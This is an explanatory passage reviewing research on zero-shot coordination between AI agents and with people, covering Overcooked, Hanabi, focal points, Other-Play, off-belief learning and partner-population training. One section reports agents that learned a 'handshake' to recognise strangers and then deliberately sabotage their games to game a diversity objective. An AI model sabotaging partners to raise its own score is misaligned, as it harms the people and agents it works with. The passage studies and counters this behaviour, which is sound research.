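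The ring looks like the dinner game, with clockwise and anticlockwise in place of Luigi's and Fabio's. A clash of directions explains the first collision, but not why the agent kept pushing forward when it could have stepped back or turned round. It may never have faced a blocked path in training, since copies of the agent all travelled the same way. Similarly, the agent at the top pot may have been waiting for its partner to follow a convention, or it may have had no practice with soup in the bottom pot.

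### Clashing conventions or unfamiliar states?

Carroll and colleagues considered that the human-aware learner might have done better simply because it practised in more states, whether or not BC resembled a person. BC plays more randomly than a trained agent, so training with it takes the learner into a wider range of states. The gold-standard comparison cannot rule this out, because an agent trained with the proxy has also practised in the states the proxy creates.

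Carroll and colleagues offered two checks. Population-based training should expose an agent to more variety than self-play, but its agents failed in the same way. This is weak evidence, since three agents that learn together can settle on shared habits. The joint planner is a better check because it computes a new plan from whatever state it is in, so unfamiliar states can't explain why it did badly with the proxy. Its failure shows that a wrong assumption about the partner is enough to cause a large loss in score. But the main error in its plans seems to have been assuming the partner would be faster than it was, which is not a clash of conventions, and the neural networks may have failed for a different reason. The researchers accepted that training in a wide enough range of states might recover most of the lost score.

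*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott et al., 2021) tests the two problems separately. In a state test, the right action is the same whoever the partner is, such as delivering a soup that someone has left on a counter. In a partner test, the right action depends on the partner. For example, if the partner stands still, the agent should take over their work. Among agents trained with models of people, starting training from states recorded in human games raised scores on nearly every kind of test, but average reward with 20 simulated partners stayed level or fell. No trained agent scored above 65% on the tests, whereas a hand-designed planner scored 86% on the state tests and 95% on partner tests that needed no memory. Unfamiliar states were a real weakness, but reducing it did not make these agents better partners on average.

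Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) made a stronger case for the rival explanation in *OvercookedV2*. They played with Carroll and colleagues' published agents and found that some stalled even in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen. If a person left plates on several counters, an agent might stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion, even though it still had everything it needed to make soup.

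They also devised a small game in which unfamiliar states are the only problem. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons. Button a lights bulb 2a for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. Both players gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Bob can always win by answering "cat" to even bulbs and "dog" to odd ones, whichever button Alice presses, so the players don't need a convention. But in self-play, Alice settles on particular buttons, and Bob learns only about the bulbs those buttons light. Ten pairs trained this way did well with their own partners but failed when the researchers mixed the pairs. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every Alice.

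The two explanations predict different results from more practice. If unfamiliar states are the problem, an agent should improve after practising in the situations that strangers create, even with no stranger present. If clashing conventions are the problem, such practice should help much less, because the agent would still be learning to fit its own copy's habits. Two cooks who can recover from any position will still lose time if one always heads clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

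### Practising in other pairs' kitchens

Gessler and colleagues tested this in the five original kitchens. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and another ten with varied starting states. In the second group, every pair of agents played together before each of ten rounds of training, and the researchers saved every tenth state. Each agent then went back to self-play, starting its games from randomly chosen saved states. An agent could therefore start from a confused situation that two other agents had created, but it learned only with copies of itself. Both groups received the same total training. Each pairing then played 500 games.

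| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play | Ordinary training: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Cross-play scores more than doubled in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, and no pairing still failed completely. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the gap between self-play and cross-play comes from unfamiliar states, and that the original Overcooked is therefore a poor test of zero-shot coordination. Both players can see the whole kitchen, and most layouts have few good strategies, so competent agents can usually work out how to play with a new partner from what they see.

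Forced Coordination supports this conclusion best, because the gap there shrank from 61 points to 8. The gap shrank from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit, and only from 118 to 71 in Coordination Ring. Part of the remaining gap in Coordination Ring arose because self-play also improved, as some agents found faster routines worth about 300 points. Even so, Coordination Ring has the most obvious choice between two conventions, and it kept the largest gap after the extra practice, as the convention explanation would predict.

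The saved states also came from the same ten agents that later met in the test, so the agents had practised in the kinds of muddle that group produces, and a person might produce others. This matters in the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, where Gessler and colleagues found no gap but Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents wait for people at the wrong pot. The separately trained agents may have shown no gap because they shared that habit.

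The gap also varies a lot between implementations. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, trained ten agents by ordinary self-play in the same kitchens. In Forced Coordination, these agents averaged 200 in self-play, almost the same as Gessler and colleagues' agents, but only 10 in cross-play, where Gessler and colleagues' agents averaged 138. In Cramped Room, the gap was 66 points, compared with 2 for Gessler and colleagues' agents. Kang and colleagues attribute such gaps to clashing conventions, but these scores would fit either explanation. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, provide more direct evidence of differing habits. They compared self-play agents trained across many kitchens. When holding an onion just below a pot in Counter Circuit, some tended to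 turn to the pot and others to walk past it.

### Kitchens where competence is not enough

Gessler and colleagues then built new kitchens in which each cook sees only nearby squares. There are several ingredients, and the required recipe appears on a display that only one cook can see. Players lose points for delivering the wrong dish. In the Grounded Coordination kitchens, the informed cook can press a button that shows the recipe to the other cook, but players also lose points for each press. The Test-Time Protocol kitchens have no such button, but both cooks learn whether each delivery was correct, so they can work out a code as they play. In the Demo Cook kitchens, the informed cook can show the recipe only by starting to make it.

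Each kind of kitchen has two versions. Agents averaged between 137 and 194 points in self-play, with or without varied starting states, but scored far lower in cross-play.

| Kitchen | Cross-play, ordinary training | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 |
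| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 |

Scores varied so much between pairings that the smaller differences mean little. The only large improvement was in the simple Demo Cook kitchen, where an ingredient in the pot is evidence about the recipe. An agent trained in enough situations can use that evidence with any partner.

In the other kitchens, self-play agents had invented codes, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter to stand for a recipe. These codes avoided the button's penalty and worked perfectly between copies of the same agent. With a partner from another training run, the agents repeatedly stalled or delivered the wrong dish. Practice in unfamiliar states cannot fix this, because nothing in the kitchen shows which recipe an onion on the counter stands for.

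## How can strangers settle on the same convention without any history?

An agent that has never met its partner cannot know the codes the partner learned in training. But human strangers often make matching choices without communicating. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if neither could contact the other. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Any other time and place would have worked as well if both had chosen it. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, an option that people tend to choose because they expect it to stand out to others too.

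### Naming the same flower

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested this with open questions such as "name any flower". Some people could answer however they liked, while others were asked to try to give the same answer as an unknown partner in the room. Geurts (2015), in *Common salience*, lists the most common answers to four of the questions. If pᵢ is the share of people who gave answer i, two people chosen at random match with a probability of about Σ pᵢ². The match rates below use this formula and are ranges because the list omits the rarer answers.

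| Question | Top answers, free choice | Top answers, trying to match | Match rate, free choice | Match rate, trying to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any flower | Rose 35%, daffodil 14% | Rose 67%, daisy 13% | 16–19% | 47–48% |
| Any year | 1971 8%, 1990 7% | 1990 61%, 2000 11% | 2–6% | 39–40% |
| Any colour | Blue 39%, red 33% | Red 59%, blue 28% | 27–29% | 42–44% |
| Any positive number | 7 11%, 2 10% | 1 40%, 7 14% | 3–6% | 21–23% |

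Trying to match raised the match rate on every question, and at least sixfold on the question about years. But even on the question about flowers, slightly more than half of the pairs would have failed to match.

Geurts discusses the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's 1989 objection that salience alone gives people no reason to choose an option. Suppose A and B both find Grand Central salient and know this about each other. Each still has no reason to go there unless the other will, so neither ever gets a reason to go. Geurts replies that people are not perfectly rational, and that it is sensible for each to take the other's limits into account.

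Level-k reasoning avoids the regress by starting from a level-0 player, who picks whatever comes to mind without thinking about the partner. A level-1 player expects a level-0 partner and names what such a person would probably pick, a level-2 player expects a level-1 partner, and so on. In the closely related cognitive hierarchy theories, a player may expect a mixture of lower levels.

In team reasoning, each player looks for a rule that would serve both of them well if both followed it, such as "choose the odd one out", instead of predicting what the partner will do. The players still have to think of the same rule.

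Both accounts can explain the roses, but the other answers are harder for level-k reasoning to explain. People choosing freely picked blue more often than red, so a level-1 player who knew this would say blue. Yet most people trying to match said red, which level-k reasoning can explain only if people misjudge what others would pick. The number 1 accounted for about 5% of free choices but 40% of attempts to match, and a rule such as "take the first one" leads straight to it.

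Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, set up choices in which the two kinds of reasoning can lead to different answers. Students could win $5 by choosing the same option as a partner from two American presidents and one Chinese city. They first shuffled the options on cards, so that they couldn't match by both picking the first one listed. Other students had to find the option different from the rest.

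| Options | Chose the city when trying to match | Match rate | Chose the city when looking for the different one |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Tianjin | 64% | 47% | 87% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Shanghai | 38% | 33% | 92% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Tianjin | 22% | 34% | 80% |
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Shanghai | 74% | 58% | 94% |

Students faced with Lincoln and Washington matched only slightly more often than the 33% expected from random choice. Yet nearly all students could identify the city as the odd one out when asked to. Gneezy and Rottenstreich conclude that famous options lead people to guess what others find salient, even when no option is clearly the most salient and picking the odd one out would give a clear answer.

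An earlier study by Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, which Gneezy and Rottenstreich discuss, found that groups can differ in how they coordinate. When Dutch participants tried to match each other's choice from a list of Mannheim and four capital cities, 44% chose Mannheim, although only 17% guessed that others would pick it freely. English participants who saw Calais and four capitals mostly chose Paris. A Dutch and an English player might therefore fail to match, even though each had a good method for coordinating with people from their own country.

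Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden found that people matched their partners' answers more often when they could give any answer than when they had to choose from a restricted set. Each rule people used would have worked better in the restricted sets if everyone had followed it, but people tended to use different rules for the two kinds of question.

### Ten levers without labels

Roses and famous presidents help people coordinate because people share a culture. Language models can draw on some of that culture because they learn from human text, but an agent that has learned only from its own rewards has none of it. Hu and colleagues therefore asked what strangers can do using only the structure of the game. In their version of zero-shot coordination, designers may agree on a training method but share no names for actions, observations or states, so the lever one designer calls "lever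 3" may be "lever 7" to another.

Treutlein and colleagues call this label-free coordination and define it as a game between the designers. Each designer receives a randomly relabelled copy of the same problem, trains a full set of agents on it and keeps one. The kept agents then play together. A designer's strategy is the learning algorithm, and the designers want one that gives a high average score when they all use it.

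Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten levers. As in the earlier lever example, two players earn nothing unless they pull the same lever, but now nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. An agent trained by self-play learns to pull one of the nine, since that earns the most when its partner is a copy of itself. But without labels the nine are indistinguishable, and two strangers who each pick one of them at random match one time in nine on average, earning about 0.11 per round. Only the tenth lever can be identified from the rewards alone, and if both players pull it, they earn 0.9 every time.

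A compromise does not help. Suppose both players pull the tenth lever with probability q and otherwise choose at random among the nine. Their average reward is

0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9

The expected payoff is 0.11 when q = 0 and 0.9 when q = 1. At q = ½ it is only about 0.25, because the players often choose different kinds of lever. For two strangers, the odd lever's predictability makes it the best choice as long as its payoff exceeds 1/9.

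Pulling the 0.9 lever is right only with a partner whose designer also prepared it to play with strangers. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent trained to play well with a varied group of self-play agents would choose among the other nine levers, because self-play agents never pull the 0.9 lever. The agent would earn about 0.11 with those partners, whereas pulling the 0.9 lever would earn it 0.

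People may not always see the appeal of the odd lever either. In *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) studied games with three equilibria, where two were interchangeable and the third was best for the team. People were less likely to use team reasoning when both interchangeable equilibria paid more than the third, as the nine levers do here.

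### Training with a relabelled partner

Other-Play, the training method that Hu and colleagues proposed, applies the reasoning behind the tenth lever to larger games. It starts from the game's symmetries. A symmetry φ is a way of relabelling states, actions and observations that leaves the game unchanged. If P gives the probability of the next state s′ after action a in state s, and R gives the reward, then φ must satisfy

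P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a) and R(φ(s), φ(a)) = R(s, a)

and the probabilities of observations must be unchanged in the same way. Consider a robot looking for a goal in the middle of a square room. Turning the map upside down changes nothing, provided that "up" and "down" also change places among the robot's actions. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, but one that moves the tenth is not.

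A symmetry also turns a policy into another policy that does the same thing under different labels. If π₂ always pulls lever 3, φ(π₂) always pulls whichever lever φ puts in its place. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest score J(π₁, π₂). But a stranger who learned the equivalent of π₂ may have labelled everything differently, so from the agent's point of view the stranger could be playing φ(π₂) for any symmetry φ. With no reason to think one relabelling likelier than another, the sensible target is the average over Φ, the set of all symmetries:

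maximize E_{φ∼Φ} [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

This formula relabels only one player, whereas two strangers may each have their own labels. Hu and colleagues show that it makes no difference:

E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ] = E_{φ₁,φ} [ J(φ₁(π₁), φ₁(φ(π₂))) ] = E_{φ₁,φ₂} [ J(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(π₂)) ]

The first step relabels both players in the same way, which cannot change their score. The second step works because φ₁ followed by a random φ is equally likely to be any symmetry, whatever φ₁ was. The result is the average score of two strangers who use independent labels. This average is 1/9 for a policy that always pulls one of the nine equal levers and 0.9 for one that always pulls the tenth. In 30 training runs on the lever game, Other-Play agents settled on the tenth lever and earned 0.9 with themselves and with each other.

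The method needs only a small change to self-play. At the start of each training game, the program picks a random symmetry for each player and uses it to relabel the game that player sees. In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. One player may see a red card where the other sees a blue one, so the program translates the hints that pass between them.

The two players must get different relabellings. If both saw the same rearranged colours, they could still agree that a red hint means "play your newest card", because they would both see the same cards as red. With separate rearrangements, the partner receives the hint as red in one game and as green in the next, so the code stops working. A code based on ranks still works, because the ranks are not interchangeable. Each colour has three 1s but only one 5, and the players must build each stack from 1 upwards.

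### Other-Play in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues tested four training methods on two-player Hanabi, with twelve agents for each. During training, some agents also had to predict whether each of their own cards was playable, safe to discard or still unknown.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| Basic, with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
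| Extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| Extra task, with Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-Play barely lowered self-play scores and greatly improved play with strangers, but it accounted for only part of the rise in cross-play score from 2.52 to 22.07. The extra task alone brought the score to 17.65. Hu and colleagues think the task helps because it encourages agents to act on what they actually know about their cards. Adding Other-Play raised the score by another 4.4 points, or only 1.4 when the worst agent in each group is excluded.

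In the recorded games, one basic agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play eliminated codes that depended on a particular colour. An agent could still give every colour hint the same secret meaning, because rearranging the colours would not affect it. The worst partner among the basic Other-Play agents, for example, used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

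Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, in varying order. Two people played each deck, one with each agent, so that an unlucky deal would affect both agents equally.

People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three, which would be unlikely if the agents were equally good (p = .004). An earlier hand-written program designed to work with people had averaged about 15, so the Other-Play agent roughly matched it. A higher score does not mean that people enjoy the partnership, and people have disliked a learned Hanabi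 partner.

The self-play agent in this test was a stronger published agent, not one from the group that scored 2.52. It averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random starting points, but people scored only 9.15 with it. Agents with the same network design and training method can evidently agree on habits that are foreign to people.

### Symmetries that nobody has listed

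Other-Play requires its designers to supply the game's symmetries. This is easy in Hanabi, where the colours are obviously interchangeable, but harder in a game with a complicated map or thousands of possible states. Treutlein and colleagues note that finding all the symmetries of such a game is, in general, as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels.

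Relabelling also requires exact symmetry. In a ring-shaped kitchen that is identical to its mirror image, going clockwise and going anticlockwise are symmetric. Moving the serving hatch one square to the left breaks that symmetry. The two directions may still be almost equally good, and separately trained agents may still choose different ones, but relabelling can no longer reveal this mismatch.

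Even a complete list of symmetries may leave more than one solution. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a game of two levers and two rounds. The players earn 1 for each round in which they pull the same lever and lose 1 for each round in which they don't, and each sees the other's choice after the first round. Without labels, they can only choose at random in the first round, which earns 0 on average. Half the time they match by luck, and the lever they both pulled is now something they have in common.

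If two players choose the same lever in the first round, both can repeat it or both can switch to the other one. Either plan earns 1 in the second round after a match and 0 on average after a mismatch, when the players go back to choosing at random. Matches and mismatches are equally likely, so the average is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, the most that Other-Play can achieve here. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they lose 1 after every match, and their average falls to −½. If half of all training runs learn each plan, strangers average 0, the same as if they had learned nothing.

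Hu and colleagues argued that Other-Play is the best method two designers could share. Their proof assumed that its objective has a single best solution, which is false in this game. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this flaw, rather than imperfect training, may explain why the basic Other-Play agents scored more than 8 points lower when paired with each other than with themselves.

Treutlein and colleagues address this by having every designer rank the competing solutions in the same way. Each designer trains several policies with Other-Play, rewrites each policy's games in a form that doesn't depend on labels, and runs them through a neural network that gives each game a number. The designer then keeps the policy with the highest average. The network's weights are random, but every designer uses the same ones. When designers chose among 32 policies, their agents came close to the best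 possible score with strangers. Treutlein and colleagues also proved that an idealized version of the method is optimal for label-free coordination.

Designers who can share a random network could almost as easily agree on "always repeat", so Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the formal problem did not serve its purpose. They proposed that designers should share only high-level ideas, not code, settings or random seeds. They admitted that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. A preference for simple plans might count as an idea, and it would favour repeating over switching, which would make repetition a focal point for designers.

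In another of their examples, better ranking would not help because Other-Play never learns the policy Treutlein and colleagues would prefer, in which both players choose at random after a mismatch until they match. The players have different jobs in a later round, so they are no longer interchangeable. Other-Play instead learns to have one player switch levers while the other stays put. This scores higher than choosing at random when the players agree on who switches, but nothing in the game indicates which of them should.

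### Taking a hint literally

Another approach prevents agents from reading secret meanings into each other's actions. In Hanabi, a player who is told that a card is green knows that it is green, whatever the partner intended. The player can infer that the card is also playable only if the partner tends to hint playable cards. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) trained agents to begin with only the literal information.

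In Off-Belief Learning, an agent interprets its partner's past actions as if a fixed policy π₀ had chosen them, but expects everyone to follow a new policy π₁ from now on. The simplest π₀ chooses every action at random. A random player is equally likely to give a hint whatever cards it sees, so the agent can't infer any intention from its choice of hint. The agent learns only what the hint reveals under the rules, such as the colour of a card.

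Let h be what the agent has seen and done so far. The method first works out B(s | h), the probability of each possible state s (in Hanabi, each possible hand of its own) if π₀ had played up to now. It then calculates the value of each action a:

Q(a | h) = Σₛ B(s | h) × [expected reward from taking a in s and following π₁ afterwards]

The new policy, π₁, chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the action's value and a small T means that the policy nearly always takes the best action. In a game where players take turns, this rule determines π₁ completely. On the last turn, the beliefs determine the value of each action, and so the policy. That determines the policy on the second-to-last turn, and so on back to the start. Two designers who use the same π₀ and T should therefore arrive at the same policy, without listing any symmetries.

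Hu and colleagues tried the method on a small game with a cat or a dog behind a barrier. Alice can see which it is. She can switch a light on or off as a signal, remove the barrier, which subtracts 5 from the reward, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob then either guesses the animal, gaining 10 if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess for a reward of 0.5.

Self-play pairs used the light, which uses no points. Some learned that "on" means cat and others that it means dog, so with strangers they gained 10 in about half of the pairings and lost 10 in the rest. An off-belief Bob learns nothing from the light, since a random Alice could have switched it on for either animal, so he takes the 0.5 instead of guessing. Removing the barrier uses 5 points but lets him see the animal and guess correctly for 10, which leaves 5. Alice expects Bob to guess sensibly, so she removes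 the barrier. Agents from all ten training runs learned this solution and earned 5 when paired with each other.

Level-k training failed to find the solution in which Alice pays to show Bob the animal. The level-1 Alice expects Bob's next move to be random, so she sees no point in paying and ends the game for a reward of 1. At higher levels, the agents used arbitrary light signals instead. Level-k training has a similar problem in the lever game. With a partner who pulls levers at random, choosing any of the nine levers earns 0.1 on average, while choosing the tenth earns only 0.09. A level-1 agent therefore picks one of the nine arbitrarily, and higher-level agents copy that choice.

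An agent that takes hints only literally ignores useful evidence in Hanabi, because partners usually have reasons for their hints. Hu and colleagues therefore repeated the training. At level 2, an agent interprets past actions as if a level-1 agent had taken them, and so expects its partner to have shared useful facts. At level 3, it interprets them as level-2 actions, and so on. Each level adds one step of inference that separate training runs can reproduce.

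They paired these agents with copies of themselves, with agents from separate runs of the same method, and with a model trained to imitate human players' games from an online board game site.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play with the extra task | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Level-k | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
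| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level-1 agents scored nearly 21 out of 25 without any conventions. They knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. For roughly another 28%, they knew only the rank, but the cards Hu and colleagues inspected were safe to play whatever their colour. By level 4, the agents scored almost as high as Other-Play in self-play, and their score dropped by only about a third of a point when they played with strangers.

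The difference is larger in the proxy column. Other-Play agents scored nearly as well as off-belief agents when paired with each other, but only about half as well when paired with the proxy. They had come to rely on rank hints to tell a partner to play a card. With an agent that Hu and colleagues had steered towards colour hints, Other-Play agents averaged 4.05 and level-4 off-belief agents averaged 21.78. Deeper inference did not always help, however, as the off-belief score with a partner that used rank hints fell from 15.99 at level 2 to 14.46 at level 4.

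These proxy scores are not comparable with the 15.75 that people achieved with Other-Play, because here a pair that lost all its lives scored 0. They also come from a single imitation of human play, so they are weaker evidence about people than the test with 20 players. The level-k result is a useful correction to Hu and colleagues' earlier attempt at the method, which never averaged more than 2.5 in cross-play. A different implementation reached 17.17 in Hanabi, although the method's failure in the lever game had made low scores seem inevitable. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) took up the approach again.

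Off-belief learning has a corresponding weakness in games where players move at the same time. In a one-move game, there are no earlier moves to interpret, so the method is the same as self-play and may choose either restaurant in the dinner game. Hu and colleagues suggest putting the moves in an artificial order and hiding each one until all the players have moved. This makes the policy unique again, but not always good. In the lever game, the second player assumes the first chose at random and, when T is small, chooses almost evenly among the nine levers with a reward of 1. The first player's best reply is to do the same, and both score about 0.11. Other-Play scores 0.9 in this game because its agents look for a choice that strangers can make together.

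Neither method teaches an agent to revise its reading of a partner during a game. Hu and colleagues point out that people do this and often establish new conventions while they play.

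## Does practice with many partners prepare an agent for a new one?

Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning help most when the partner's designer has used the same method, a condition that human partners can't meet. Because partners will have their own habits, another approach is to have the agent practice with many of them before it meets a new one.

The usual recipe has two stages. Researchers first build a partner population, π₁ to πₙ, and freeze it so that its members stop learning. They then use reinforcement learning to train one new agent, whose policy π should maximize its average score over the population:

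(1/n) Σᵢ J(π, πᵢ)

Each training game pairs the agent with a partner chosen at random. The partners are frozen, so the score can rise only if the agent learns to work with them. The agent is not told which partner it has, so if it has memory, it can score higher by watching the partner and responding. Carroll and colleagues' population-trained agents, by contrast, all kept learning together.

### Fictitious Co-Play

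Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced a widely used version of the method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents by self-play from different random starting points, so that the agents could settle on different conventions, such as moving clockwise or anticlockwise round a ring. Each run lasted a billion steps, and the program saved a copy of the agent every ten million steps. From each run the researchers kept the untrained agent, the fully trained agent, and the copy that came closest to earning half the final reward. This gave them 96 partners from only 32 training runs.

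The early copies stand in for people with little skill. A fully trained partner does its share of the work, so an agent that practises only with experts rarely has to finish an abandoned job or walk round someone who is standing still. A half-trained partner does some of the work but wastes many steps, and an untrained one acts at random. These partners only loosely resemble human beginners, who probably know what a soup needs and are just slow with the keys. But people in the later test spent most of their time not moving, and agents trained only with experts would hardly ever have seen a partner do that.

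Strouse and colleagues trained other agents without the early copies to find out what those copies contributed. The table gives the average number of soups a pair delivered in 540 timesteps, across the five kitchens.

| Partner in the test | All three copies | Fully trained copies only | Fully trained copies with varied network designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
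| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Varying the network designs helped when the early copies were missing, but added nothing when they were present. The number of training runs mattered less than the range of skill. With only four runs, which supplied twelve partners, the full method delivered 8.4 soups with the proxy, well above the 4.7 from training with 32 experts. The score levelled off at around 32 runs and was 10.8 with 128. The benefit of a wide range of skill fits the finding that much of the trouble in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar states, because unskilled partners leave a kitchen in many states that experts never create.

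The researchers then recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of agents. Pairs that included the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than pairs with a self-play agent, an agent from a group of 32 that had learned together, or an agent trained with an imitation of a person (p < .001 for each). It did at least as well as the others in every kitchen. In kitchens with two pots, it used its favourite pot about 56% of the time, compared with about 57% for people. The other agents used one pot much more than the other, the habit that had left Carroll and colleagues' agents waiting in the wrong place.

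After every second game, people said which of their last two partners they preferred. They favoured the Fictitious Co-Play agent over all the others, though their preference over the imitation-trained agent was only just significant (p = .047). They also preferred the imitation-trained agent to the one from the group of 32, though both delivered about the same number of soups.

The comparison with human data is less decisive than the paper's title suggests. Strouse and colleagues recorded five human games per kitchen, fewer than half as many as Carroll and colleagues. They trained the imitation agent on half of this data and the proxy on the other half. The experiment shows that training with a varied set of simulated partners can beat training on a small amount of human data.

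### Which differences between partners matter?

Random starting points leave the variety of conventions to chance, so later methods reward variety while the population is training. Maximum Entropy Population-based Training pays a bonus when the population's average policy is hard to predict. A related measure, which Zhang and colleagues used to compare populations, is

D(s) = H(π̄(· | s)) − (1/n) Σᵢ H(πᵢ(· | s))

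Here π̄ is the average of the partners' policies in state s, and H is entropy, which is zero when a policy always picks the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. If one partner always turns left in state s and another always turns right, each has an entropy of 0, but their average has an entropy of 1 bit, so D = 1. If both toss a coin, the average still has an entropy of 1 bit, but D = 0 because the two behave alike.

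Partners can act differently without needing different treatment. In the dinner game, one partner might cycle to Luigi's and another take the bus, but the best response to both is to go to Luigi's. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives an Overcooked example in which two pairs of cooks divide the job in the same way but walk different routes. The cooks could swap partners and make just as many soups, but a measure based on actions treats the two pairs as entirely different.

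An agent gains more from practising with partners that have different best responses. Cross-play scores can help to find them. Suppose a collection D already contains some conventions, and its coverage is the average score that a future partner would get with whichever member of D suits it best. Sarkar and colleagues show that adding a new convention π raises the coverage by at least

p(π) × [J(π, π) − max_{π′∈D} J(π, π′)]

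where p(π) is the probability of meeting a partner who uses π. With invented numbers, suppose one future partner in ten uses a convention worth 200 points. If the best match in the collection already earns 150 with that partner, adding the convention gains 5 points on average. If the best match earns only 20, it gains 18. So the most useful additions work well with themselves and badly with everything in the collection, and a program can search for them by rewarding high self-play scores and low cross-play scores.

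### Partners that learn to sabotage

A pair rewarded for low cross-play scores can learn almost the same strategy as an earlier pair, plus a way to recognize strangers and ruin their game. In Sarkar and colleagues' example, one cook begins by putting a plate in an odd place. A copy of its usual partner picks the plate up, and the two then cook normally. If the plate stays where it is, the cook treats its partner as a stranger and sabotages the game. The researchers call such a signal a handshake. It barely lowers the pair's self-play score but makes the cross-play score very low, so the pair appears to have found a new convention when it has only learned to sabotage strangers. In Hanabi, agents trained in a similar way deliberately played unplayable cards to end the game.

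An agent learns little from practicing with a saboteur, because every action leads to the same low score once the sabotage begins. Sarkar and colleagues' method, CoMeDi, discourages sabotage with "mixed-play." A training game begins with a random mixture of moves from self-play and cross-play, then switches without notice, at a random moment, to ordinary self-play, in which the players earn reward for cooking. A missing handshake no longer shows that the rest of the game will reward failure, so a cook that turns to sabotage loses points it could have earned. In a test with people in Overcooked, an agent trained on CoMeDi's conventions scored higher than agents trained by self-play or with a population chosen for varied actions, and people rated it more highly.

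### Searching for the agent's weaknesses

CoMeDi looks for partners that are incompatible with one another, but some of them may already be easy for the agent in training. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for partners that the current agent handles badly. The method freezes the agent, trains a new partner that exposes the agent's weaknesses, and adds that partner to a store. It then trains the agent with partners drawn evenly from the store, and repeats the cycle. Without the store, the agent can forget how to play with earlier partners. Removing it lowered average scores in five of the six tasks.

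The method measures weakness by cooperative regret. For a partner π with best response BR(π),

regret = J(BR(π), π) − J(agent, π)

Regret is the reward the agent misses by not playing the best response. Wang and colleagues show with a small game that regret still favours bad partners, even though a partner who ruins every game causes no regret, since nobody could have done better.

| | Partner picks X | Partner picks Y |
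|---|---|---|
| Agent picks A | 5 | 1 |
| Agent picks B | 5 | 0 |

If the partner picks X, the agent earns 5 whatever it does, and its regret is 0. If the partner picks Y and the agent picks A with probability p, the agent earns p when it could have earned 1, so its regret is 1 − p. A partner that maximizes regret therefore picks Y, which is worse for both players whatever the agent does.

ROTATE adds a second reward for the partner, equal to λ times its score with its best response. In this game, X is then worth 5λ to the partner and Y is worth 1 − p + λ, so any λ above ¼ is enough to make it pick X. Wang and colleagues prove a general version. A partner that maximizes the combined reward must be able to earn at least

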